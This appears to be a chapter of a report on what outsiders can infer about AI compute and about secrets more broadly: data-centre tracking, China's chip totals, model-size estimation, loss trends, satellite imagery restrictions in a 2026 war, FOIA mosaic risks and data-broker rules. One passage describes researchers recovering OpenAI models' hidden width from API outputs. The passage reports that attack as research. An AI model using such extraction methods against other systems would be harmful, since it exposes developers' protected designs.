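Plans also change, so it is worth continuing to check the site itself. An FAS report compared official announcements with satellite pictures of two data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the report is not an independent assessment of the method. It cites two sceptics, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. That is true of pictures alone, but Epoch AI's estimates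 also rely on permits, product specifications and sales data.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database of 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a wide 90% interval of 30% to 79% because nobody knows the world total exactly. The remaining capacity is mostly unmapped rather than secret, since the database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many small ones.

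The researchers use AI for some of the searching. When satellite images fail to turn up a site, they use AI tools to look for documents that give an address. They also use AI to find local permit databases and search the records, and to find company publications. They still do some searches by hand when they need a particular detail. The published method describes no AI system that does the whole job, from finding a site to weighing conflicting figures. But permits in the United States are spread across separate county databases, and easier searching removes much of the "practical obscurity" that once protected them.

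### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

China publishes fewer of these records, which makes Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, a harder case. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs its growth from satellite pictures, company documents and local government notices:

| Date | Main evidence | Estimated H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing after an official ceremony | 0 |
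| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with coloured smears over some cooling fans | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1, but none above Building 4, where a crane still stood | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Coloured smears over Building 4's fans, and cars parked in front | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Coloured smears over Building 5's fans | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | A government notice about the completion of Building 2 | 104,000 |

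Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving fan blades leave coloured smears. Turning fans are a good sign that a building is in use, but engineers also run fans during tests, and the smears do not show how many servers are working. The comparison in March was better evidence. Cold air makes vapour easier to see, but Building 1 and Building 4 had much the same weather, so weather does not explain why only one of them was steaming.

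Epoch AI puts the Horinger site's IT power at 170 MW in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents for the largest AI data centre in the world, in Memphis. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only about 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Horinger is safely far behind, since even if the estimate of its computing capacity were too low by a factor of three, it would have only about a fifth of Colossus 2's.

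Forecasts for the site are much less certain. The directory entry projects 351 MW by early 2028, while *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus with up to 286 MW for AI. The directory's projection depends on a reported capacity of 100,000 chips for one unfinished building, scaled down to match the 76% of server racks reportedly in use in the surrounding district.

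Horinger shows that outsiders can measure a Chinese site without having American-style permits to consult. It is much weaker evidence that they can find one, because Huawei and the local government had already announced the site. No outsider has published a true figure to check the estimate against.

### Adding up a country's chips

One large site says little about a whole country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total by adding up every way that Chinese companies can get chips:

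| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

By this estimate, Horinger has about 3% of the total. The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that file accounts. Smuggling is much harder to estimate. News of a single plot, in which executives of the server maker Supermicro allegedly planned to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

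A colleague separately estimated how much computing China would need to train and run its known models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement makes a large error less likely, but both methods are so rough that the match was partly luck, and ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

A reader of the article pointed to a speech by a Chinese official that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. If the official was counting 8-bit operations, it is about 800,000.

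Commercial trackers have more data but charge for it. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has mapped more than 1,000 Chinese sites and counts over 24 gigawatts of capacity for all kinds of computing. Only customers who buy the underlying data can check the details.

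### Guessing a model's size

A data centre's capacity limits the models a company can train there but does not reveal their size. Analysts sometimes estimate a model's size from how fast it generates text and how much it costs to use.

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, the chips have to read the parameters used for that token from memory. If a group of chips can read 20 terabytes a second and the model produces 100 tokens a second, the chips can read at most 200 gigabytes per token, or 200 billion parameters at one byte each.

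This limit is easy to get wrong. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the whole model may be many times larger. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose details are public, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. A developer can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which lets the large one write faster than the calculation allows. The outsider also has to guess which chips the company is using.

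Price is a weaker signal. If a new model costs five times as much as the last one, it may be about five times larger, or the company may have raised its profit margin. In December 2024 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI combined price and speed to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Erdil warned that the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

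In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the exact width of three OpenAI models using only the models' answers. Width is the length of the list of internal numbers that a language model turns, in its last step, into a score for every token it might write next. If the list has 1,024 numbers, every set of scores is a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns, so the researchers could find the width by collecting enough answers and counting the patterns. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older models, for less than $20. They also found the width of the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. This is a rare case of outsiders recovering a design detail exactly, though width is not the same as total size.

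### Reading the pace of progress

OpenAI's November release was about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 60% gives 0.51, so lower is better.

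OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Perplexity, the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

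One possible explanation for the sudden bend in the curve is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A forum user, gw (2026), uses public information to offer a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. Outside analysts widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. If OpenAI fixed the problem and then used the computing power it had saved up, the curve would bend in the same way.

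Both explanations predict the bend, so it does little to favour either. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help to separate them. If loss had fallen only as fast as the extra compute would predict, no other explanation would be needed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the bend is an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text was small.

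Loss is an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A rival who had stolen only the loss figures would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress in that time.

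The published chart still revealed an internal model ahead of anything OpenAI had released, and its dates and labels let gw estimate that two generations of models were five or six months apart. Brockman's remark had been public since the spring, but it became more informative once readers could compare it with the curve. Pachocki accepted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged that shared safety measures mattered more.

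### What stays hidden

The users of a data centre are often secret even when its size is known. AI developers rent computing from cloud companies, and many of those contracts are confidential. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceX's AI division as users of Colossus 2, but for the Omaha site it lists only Google DeepMind, marked "speculative".

Algorithmic improvements are even harder for outsiders to detect, because a company's buildings do not change when it finds a way to train the same model with half the computing. One METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If that is right, estimates of computing capacity would increasingly understate what a company can do. Outsiders also cannot see unreleased models until someone mentions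 them or publishes their results.

Even people with access may not be able to tell the public what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled how much AI was speeding up the research.

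### The case for being seen, and the case against

Governments and companies that agree to limit AI development need a way to check that the others are complying. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because each company measures its own loss on its own data. The size of a data centre is easier to verify, and FAS recommends satellite imagery as one of several layers of verification.

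In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed a fuller system with six largely independent layers, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers were fully independent, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But devices attached to chips work only on chips that inspectors know about, so several layers could fail together at an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the technology does not yet exist or lacks testing.

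*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. This works only if each side can see what the other is building, but the threat of sabotage gives each side a strong reason to hide its work. It also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that overestimated a rival's site, as Epoch AI did with Fairwater, might attack it.

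The risk of theft is the strongest argument for secrecy. A company may spend billions of dollars on a model whose parameters fit on a few hard drives, and a thief who copies them can use the model without paying to develop it. A 2024 RAND report listed 38 ways to steal parameters. Details of training methods would also help rivals, including any who are less careful about safety. A map of a site's generators, substations and cooling could help a saboteur, as maps of American bases may have helped Iran.

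Secrecy can also make a race worse. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until reconnaissance satellites showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. Estimates of China's data centres differ by a factor of 15, which leaves room for a similar fear. The Horinger figures give less reason for that fear, at least about the country's best-known site.

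Security and verification conflict more over what happens inside data centres than over the buildings themselves. A large data centre's location will not stay secret for long, so hiding it gives little protection, and its power supply is among the first things an inspector would want to know. The theft of a model's parameters would do great harm, and inspectors would seldom need access to them. The difficult cases are like METR's, where the evidence that best shows how fast research is moving is also what a competitor would most like to have. Letting evaluators see that evidence in confidence is a reasonable compromise, provided they can say, as METR could, when redactions affect their findings, although the public then has to trust them on the rest.

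### How large could a hidden project be?

Public data gives a rough idea of how large a project with its own building could be without public trackers noticing it. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below about 100 MW. At that size, a data centre with chips like those at Colossus 2 would have nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents, and one with chips like those at Horinger would have about 48,000. The world's leading data centres had about 100,000 in mid-2024. An overlooked project could therefore be as large as the leading data centres of mid-2024, but only about a tenth the size of Colossus 2.

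That gap should widen, because the record for a single site has been doubling every seven months. But better algorithms let a fixed number of chips train a more capable model each year. A hidden project of constant size would fall further behind the leaders, but it could still pass a level of capability that only they had reached a few years earlier.

Chip counts give a looser limit. ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips spans about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2, so public researchers cannot tell whether that much additional computing exists in China. If it does, most of it is probably spread among many ordinary buyers, and gathering it for one project would create the large power and cooling demands that make big sites visible.

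Intelligence services can also intercept messages and recruit sources, so a government may detect a project that Epoch AI misses. A secret project inside a publicly known data centre is harder to detect. The cooling fans run whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training an unannounced model, so an observer needs evidence from inside the building to tell which.

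## 2026: Limits on satellite imagery and public records

People who track missile silos, troop movements and data centres depend on commercial satellite images, which governments can try to cut off. In 2026 the United States did this for much of the Middle East without issuing a formal order.

### Licences and shutter control

Since 1992, American companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to run an imaging satellite. A 1994 policy, summarised in the White House fact sheet *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, added shutter control to the licence terms. The Commerce Secretary could make a company limit what it collected or sold if the Defense Secretary saw a threat to national security or the Secretary of State saw one to foreign policy. Such an order is largely shielded from challenge under the constitutional protection of the press because it goes to a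 licence holder and not to a newspaper, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026).

Shutter control worked best while American companies had the sharpest commercial satellites. In 2018 the Aerospace Corporation (2018) warned that it would be ineffective if it applied only to American systems. The Commerce Department rewrote the rules two years later. The current text, eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sorts satellites into three tiers:

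- **Tier 1:** sellers outside the American licensing system, such as foreign companies, already offer much the same pictures. Shutter control does not apply.
- **Tier 2:** only other American licence holders offer such pictures. The government can order a halt.
- **Tier 3:** nobody else offers such pictures. The government can order a halt and can also set temporary conditions.

Blocking a picture achieves little if the buyer can get a similar one abroad, so the tiers let the government block pictures only where doing so might work. As foreign satellites improve, American ones move down to Tier 1, where the government can't block their pictures. Even when it can, an interagency agreement asks officials to restrict the smallest area for the shortest period necessary, and to consider milder measures such as delaying or blurring the pictures. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy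 group, said in Breaking Defense's *Commerce slashes restrictions on remote sensing sats* (2020) that much of the burden had shifted from satellite companies to the security agencies.

Since 1996, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment has barred American companies from selling satellite pictures of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign sellers. For more than two decades, regulators set the limit at two metres per pixel and also applied it to Gaza and other occupied Palestinian territory. Michigan Public's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* (2023) reports that by 2020 at least a dozen companies in eight countries were selling much sharper pictures, so regulators lowered the limit to 40 centimetres. The limit remains in every American licence, though it now hides little detail.

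As of May 2026, the American government had never formally used shutter control, CJR reported. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. A purchase doesn't require a formal finding that national security is at risk, and it gives journalists no order to challenge in court. Buying every picture would be much harder now that companies in many countries sell them. But the government can ask satellite companies to withhold images at no cost, and they have good reason to agree because it is their largest customer.

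### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

No other commercial company photographs the world as often as Planet, so its restrictions had the largest effect on outside observers of the Iran war:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet delays new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours |
| 9 to 11 March | Planet extends the delay to 14 days and adds all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
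| 28 March | The European Union starts delaying free Sentinel pictures of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank, and the eastern Mediterranean by 24 hours |
| 4 April | Planet withholds pictures of the region indefinitely, back to 9 March |
| By 5 July | Planet restores some access |
| 15 July | The European Union starts a 24-hour delay over the Gulf of Oman |

Sources differ on the second date. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates Planet's notice to 9 March, while CJR gives 11 March.

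Planet described the March delays as its own decision, made after consulting experts inside and outside government. In April it told customers that the government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures, but that it would still release some case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The two statements conflict unless "all" was an exaggeration.

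Vantor already had its own controls, which limit who can order new images, or buy old ones, of places where American and allied forces are operating or where an adversary is attacking. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* adds that Vantor has never given news outlets images of those forces. The company said in March that it would not delay images of Iran for journalists in its news programme, but its occasional public releases of images from the Gulf stopped within days.

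The April hold also covered pictures that some customers had probably already downloaded and still had. If the 14-day delay worked as announced, Planet had already released pictures taken up to about 21 March when it withdrew everything taken since 9 March.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet was restoring access, but in late August Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described the limits as a serious obstacle. Reuters later distributed a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, so at least some recent pictures of the Gulf had become available.

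### A delay that anyone could detect

Bellingcat checked how soon Sentinel pictures appeared after the satellites took them and found a delay over Gaza that European governments had not announced. Williams (2026) gives the example of the Palestinian city of Hebron, where Israeli forces had been demolishing homes, in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*. A satellite photographed the whole city on 26 October, but the western half of the picture did not appear until the next day.

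A European Union spokesperson attributed the delay to the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours, and declined to say whether it was meant to protect American ships. A 24-hour delay makes sense for protecting ships, because they will have moved by the time the images appear. It also hinders research on destroyed buildings much less than an indefinite hold does.

But the delays themselves reveal information. Bellingcat mapped four delayed regions. The delays for two of them, the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, dated from the American campaign against Yemen's Houthis in spring 2025. The Gulf of Oman delay followed a request from Washington during strikes on Iran. Anyone who checked the catalogue every day could see where governments had become worried, much as a blocked database query can reveal the answer. The European Union published its decision on the Gulf of Oman in July and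 removed it from the official record about two weeks later, but the delay continued.

### Sanctions and a plan for Congress

The American government does not license Chinese satellite companies, so it cannot stop them from publishing images by suspending a licence. On 8 May it instead imposed sanctions on three of them. The Space Review lists MizarVision, which had published images of American military activity during the war; The Earth Eye, which had supplied imagery to Iran; and Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which had photographed American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests.

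Sanctions cut a company off from American business and make other firms wary of dealing with it. They could hurt MizarVision, which owns no satellites and has said that some of its pictures come from Western suppliers. Chang Guang has its own satellites, and the United States had already sanctioned it for supplying imagery to the Houthis. By the American government's own account, the company went on to help Iran. If so, the earlier sanctions did not deter it, though they may have raised its costs.

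The US House Intelligence Committee has asked defence and intelligence chiefs to write a new plan for regulating satellite companies that have government contracts. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports this, citing a New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, who think the plan could give the authorities more leverage. Contract terms could restrict Tier 1 satellites, which shutter control does not cover. The terms would also need their own rule limiting restrictions to the smallest area and shortest period, because the existing rule applies to orders under the licensing system.

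### Did the limits deny Iran anything?

The case for the restrictions is that recent pictures could help Iran kill American and allied soldiers, which it was trying to do throughout the war. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its pictures for attacks. Sam Lair, a critic of the restrictions who had studied Iran's air defences, told CJR that nobody wants adversaries to use commercial pictures for targeting, but that a two-week delay solves that problem and an indefinite hold may add nothing.

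A simple calculation supports Lair. Suppose a parked aircraft has a one-in-three chance of leaving on any given day. A day-old picture then shows its current position 67% of the time. This falls to 20% after four days and 0.3% after 14, so withholding the picture for longer protects almost nothing. A fuel depot doesn't move, so Iran could have used pictures from before the war to target it.

This calculation leaves out one military use of longer holds. They can deny an attacker pictures taken after a strike, which show whether it worked and help the attacker decide whether to fire again. Such pictures can also show new shelters or a rebuilt radar site. But Iran evidently had them. It published satellite images of more than a hundred of its successful strikes, and the Washington Post confirmed their accuracy by comparing them with Planet's older pictures and European ones. Evan Hill, one of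 the reporters, concluded that Iran's targeting was "actually quite good".

CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company. The Space Review describes Iran using commercial imagery, some of which China had bought for it, but does not identify an American seller. Both accounts could be true if the pictures came from Chinese or other foreign companies. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places once American companies stopped.

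The limits may still have been useful. Iran would have kept quiet about a useful American source, and middlemen could have passed pictures on. Chinese pictures also cannot always fully replace Planet's daily coverage, especially for an Iranian-backed militia without a satellite or much money. But there is no public evidence that any attack failed because a picture was missing. The strike that damaged an American radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base came on 27 March, more than two weeks after Planet introduced its 14-day delay, so Iran probably did not need Planet's latest pictures to carry it out.

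### What journalists and aid workers lost

On 28 February a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied American involvement. Reporters used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the school, and videos to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, which pointed to the United States. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), news organisations later reported that an American military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

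Under the later restrictions, reporters would have had to wait at least two weeks for Planet's pictures of such a strike. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told GIJN that delays mainly leave investigators less certain while events are still unfolding. The investigator Benjamin Strick considers the first 24 to 72 hours the most important because governments are still putting forward competing accounts. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Iran had also imposed an internet blackout, so few photographs from the ground were getting out.

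As substitutes, investigators used free Sentinel pictures, sharper ones from Airbus at a few hundred dollars each, and a radar tool for mapping damaged buildings. The Washington Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the public had known about. It had to start from pictures that Iran had chosen to release, so the hold made American reporters more dependent on Iran's selection of evidence. Older Planet pictures showed ten damaged structures that did not appear in Iran's set.

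Other users had fewer alternatives. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation mentions people who follow refugee movements and farming, and suspects that the hold affected public understanding more than the battlefield. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that the limits also hindered work on possible war crimes, Iran's nuclear programme and the safety of camps for displaced people. Free European satellite images can show that a neighbourhood in Gaza has been destroyed, but usually not what the buildings were or which weapons hit them.

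Some critics believe the real purpose of the restrictions was to prevent embarrassment. Early in the war, satellite pictures had revealed civilian deaths and more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. The timing of the restrictions is weak evidence for this view, because Iran was attacking those bases in the same days and a government worried only about its soldiers would have acted then too. The area covered is better evidence, because it included Gaza and southern Lebanon, where American forces were not officially stationed. Protecting American bases doesn't require hiding either place, though protecting Israeli forces might.

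The restrictions may also weaken the American government's control over future satellite imagery. After Washington temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to imagery in 2025, Vantor and similar companies saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems. Common Space, a non-profit planning a satellite for aid workers and journalists, is looking for a base outside American jurisdiction. If customers move to foreign suppliers, those suppliers can afford better satellites, and more American systems will fall into Tier 1.

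### Freedom-of-information requests

American remote-sensing licence holders included 54 companies in 2024, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024). Officials could contact each of these companies directly, but government records come from thousands of offices, and the Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to answer almost anyone who asks.

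Melanie Simmons, a statistician at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), argues in a graduate thesis that AI has made it dangerous to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress wrote the Act for paper files, but agencies now release large digital datasets that software can combine. Requesters do not have to say why they want records, so one person can send many requests to different offices without revealing that they are connected. In *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, Seldon summarises the concern as being that someone could reconstruct sensitive law-enforcement information or patterns of operations.

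For example, somebody might ask one field office for its vehicle-hire invoices, another for overtime records and a third for daily counts of detainees. A language model could write the requests, extract the dates from the replies and look for changes that regularly come before a large raid, while each office would see only one routine-looking request. This is plausible because models can already do each step, but the thesis describes what requesters could do, and no adversary is publicly known to have done it.

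Simmons proposes updating the Act's procedures, applying the government's newer data-protection practices to releases, and using AI to check records for such risks before agencies release them. This check could improve on an official's general worry about mosaics if it had to list the other public records and show how they combine. A judge could then test the claim, as the mosaic theory's critics have long wanted.

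Screening releases for dangerous information would produce many false alarms. Federal agencies receive about 1.5 million records requests a year. Suppose one release in 10,000 is dangerous, and a checker catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless ones. It would catch 135 dangerous releases and flag about 75,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 550 would be right. Agencies already have long backlogs and reasons to withhold too much. If they treated each flag as grounds for refusal, the public would lose access to hundreds of harmless releases for each dangerous one stopped.

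Another possible change is to require requesters to identify themselves and explain their purpose. Congress adopted a limited version of this in 2002, when it barred intelligence agencies from answering requests by foreign governments or their representatives. A foreign service can evade such a ban by having an American file the request without mentioning the connection. Agencies that knew a reporter's purpose could also delay requests they expected to be embarrassing.

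The Deportation Data Project, based at the University of California, Berkeley, used the Act to obtain ICE's records of individual arrests and detentions, with names removed. Journalists analysed them in 2025 and found that many of the people ICE was arresting had no criminal conviction. This finding also depended on aggregation, because no single record would have shown the pattern. A rule that blocked large datasets because someone could infer an agency's operations from them would also block this work, which examined ICE's operations.

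### Withdrawn datasets

Agencies can also take down information that is already public. RCFP, a press-freedom organisation, reported that after the September 2001 attacks, New York removed satellite images of places it considered vulnerable and Illinois closed public access to government mapping systems. Federal agencies also withdrew maps and reports.

John Baker and colleagues at RAND later tested how much such withdrawals could achieve. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), they examined 629 federal map datasets and judged that fewer than 6% could be useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1% were both useful and unavailable elsewhere. This is good evidence against wholesale removal, but it is less reassuring about combinations, because a dataset that looks useless alone can become useful alongside another, as Gorman found with the fibre-optic cables.

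Some agencies chose to slow down collection of the data instead of removing it. The federal pipeline map lets the public view only one county at a time. A rule from 2000 lets people read chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios in government reading rooms, but for only ten plants a month outside their own area. The map's limit is more vulnerable to software, because a program could step through the roughly 3,100 counties in hours, whereas somebody has to visit a reading room in person. The limits also slow honest users, such as a researcher comparing accident risks across a state.

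In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed HIFLD Open, a website with hundreds of map layers showing hospitals, power lines, schools and other facilities. Approved users could still get data through a restricted system, and some layers remained available from the agencies that made them. Emergency planners, researchers and small local governments had used the open site because it put everything in one place, which could also have made it useful to an attacker. Volunteers had already copied the data, so the closure mainly stopped the official updates and will offer more protection only as the copies become outdated.

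Governments also remove data for reasons other than security. In early 2025, federal agencies took down health, climate and other pages to comply with the new administration's policies, and courts ordered some of the pages restored. Those removals had little to do with mosaics, but they give the public a reason to ask for evidence when an agency cites security, especially if the data also lets people check the agency's work.

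### The bulk-data rule

Data brokers sell information that agencies never publish. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought personal details of American service members from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 places restrictions on selling such data to six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

The rule bars American brokers from selling bulk sensitive data to those countries or to companies and people closely tied to them. "Bulk" means precise locations for more than 1,000 American devices, for example, or health or financial data on more than 10,000 people. No minimum applies to location data from listed government sites or to data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff. Removing the names does not exempt a dataset, which is sensible given how easily researchers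 have put names back on film ratings and search histories. Sales to buyers in other foreign countries need a contract that forbids passing the data on to the six.

This rule fits the problem better than most of the others. It targets large collections held by sellers who know what they have, and it doesn't restrict citizens' access to government records. But it can't stop a buyer in the United States from secretly acting for a foreign service, and a broker may not check a paying customer carefully. Privacy groups would prefer a general law limiting what companies collect, which would leave less to sell to anyone, including American agencies.

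The rule could also obstruct useful investigations. In 2024 German and American journalists used a free data sample from an American broker to follow phones in and out of military bases in Germany, showing how exposed the soldiers there were. A broker that fears penalties may turn away foreign reporters along with foreign spies. The rule exempts data that anyone can already get from government records or widely distributed media, which protects ordinary reporting and research. This exemption would probably also cover Strava's 2017 map, because the company had published it for free.

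## 2025 and 2026: How organisations reduce what can be inferred

When a government cannot keep pictures and records from the public, an organisation with a secret can still change what that material shows. Each method either lowers a signal's likelihood ratio or gives observers less time to act on it.

The watcher in the earlier example began with a 2% suspicion that an operation would start this week and reached 83% after five independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose each signal appears before 60% of operations and in 20% of ordinary weeks. The owner then has several options:

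| What the owner does | Combined likelihood ratio | Watcher's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 243 | 83% |
| Hides two signals without anyone noticing | 27 | 36% |
| Hides two signals, but the watcher notices both gaps | 108 | 69% |
| Makes all five signals twice as common in ordinary weeks | 7.6 | 13% |
| Starts the operation when only three signals have appeared | 27 | 36% |

The figure for noticed gaps assumes that the watcher thinks each gap twice as likely before an operation as at other times.

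### Auditing one's own exposure

The owner of a secret has to find the signals that could reveal it before changing them. In an exposure audit, staff collect public information as an adversary would, infer what they can, and trace each conclusion back to the items that support it. An audit can find clues to any of the four kinds of secret, but the secrets are no safer until someone acts on the results.

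*Information Environment* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes what investigators found about an American aircraft carrier. Press releases confirmed its port visits, tracking websites and forums gave coordinates, and sailors' families shared photographs and messages in online support groups. The carrier's public affairs team had posted promotions and details of its squadrons in a private group. GAO concluded that an adversary could project the ship's route from such material. Pentagon officials found this plausible, but GAO did not test whether anyone could predict a real ship's position.

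The review is stronger evidence about how the Pentagon manages the problem. Pentagon rules require security assessments in four areas, including OPSEC. GAO examined ten military services and agencies, and only the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had assessed all four areas. Three had assessed only OPSEC, three could not show that they had done the assessments, and the Navy and the Space Force said they lacked the resources.

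Nobody was responsible for what public information revealed when combined. An official who dealt with threats to missions referred GAO to the chief information officer's staff, who referred it to the intelligence and security office. The department had left the problem to individual units, such as a ship preparing to sail. The ship's captain can restrict sailors' phones but has no control over a tracking website or a sailor's parents. GAO made 12 recommendations, and the department accepted 11 in full and one in part.

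CSIS likewise recommends that the United States systematically assess how visible its activities are and include that assessment in its planning. An Army office already uses public and commercial data to profile units from the outside, but only when a unit requests it.

Israel's army uses an AI system called Morpheus to scan soldiers' public posts for bases, weapons and sensitive locations, according to Ynet's *IDF deploys new AI system to track soldiers’ social media leaks*. An information security officer reviews each alert and can tell the soldier to delete the post. Morpheus flagged thousands of cases in a trial covering about 45,000 soldiers, and in November 2025 the army was seeking legal approval to cover about 170,000.

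Written rules had not been enough. In May 2025, five months after the army decided to tighten its procedures, Israel Hayom's *IDF's digital security nightmare* (2025) reported that sensitive information was still circulating freely. Tal Pavel, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in The Media Line's *New IDF Social Media Policy for Soldiers a ‘Lost Cause’*, said nobody was implementing the policy.

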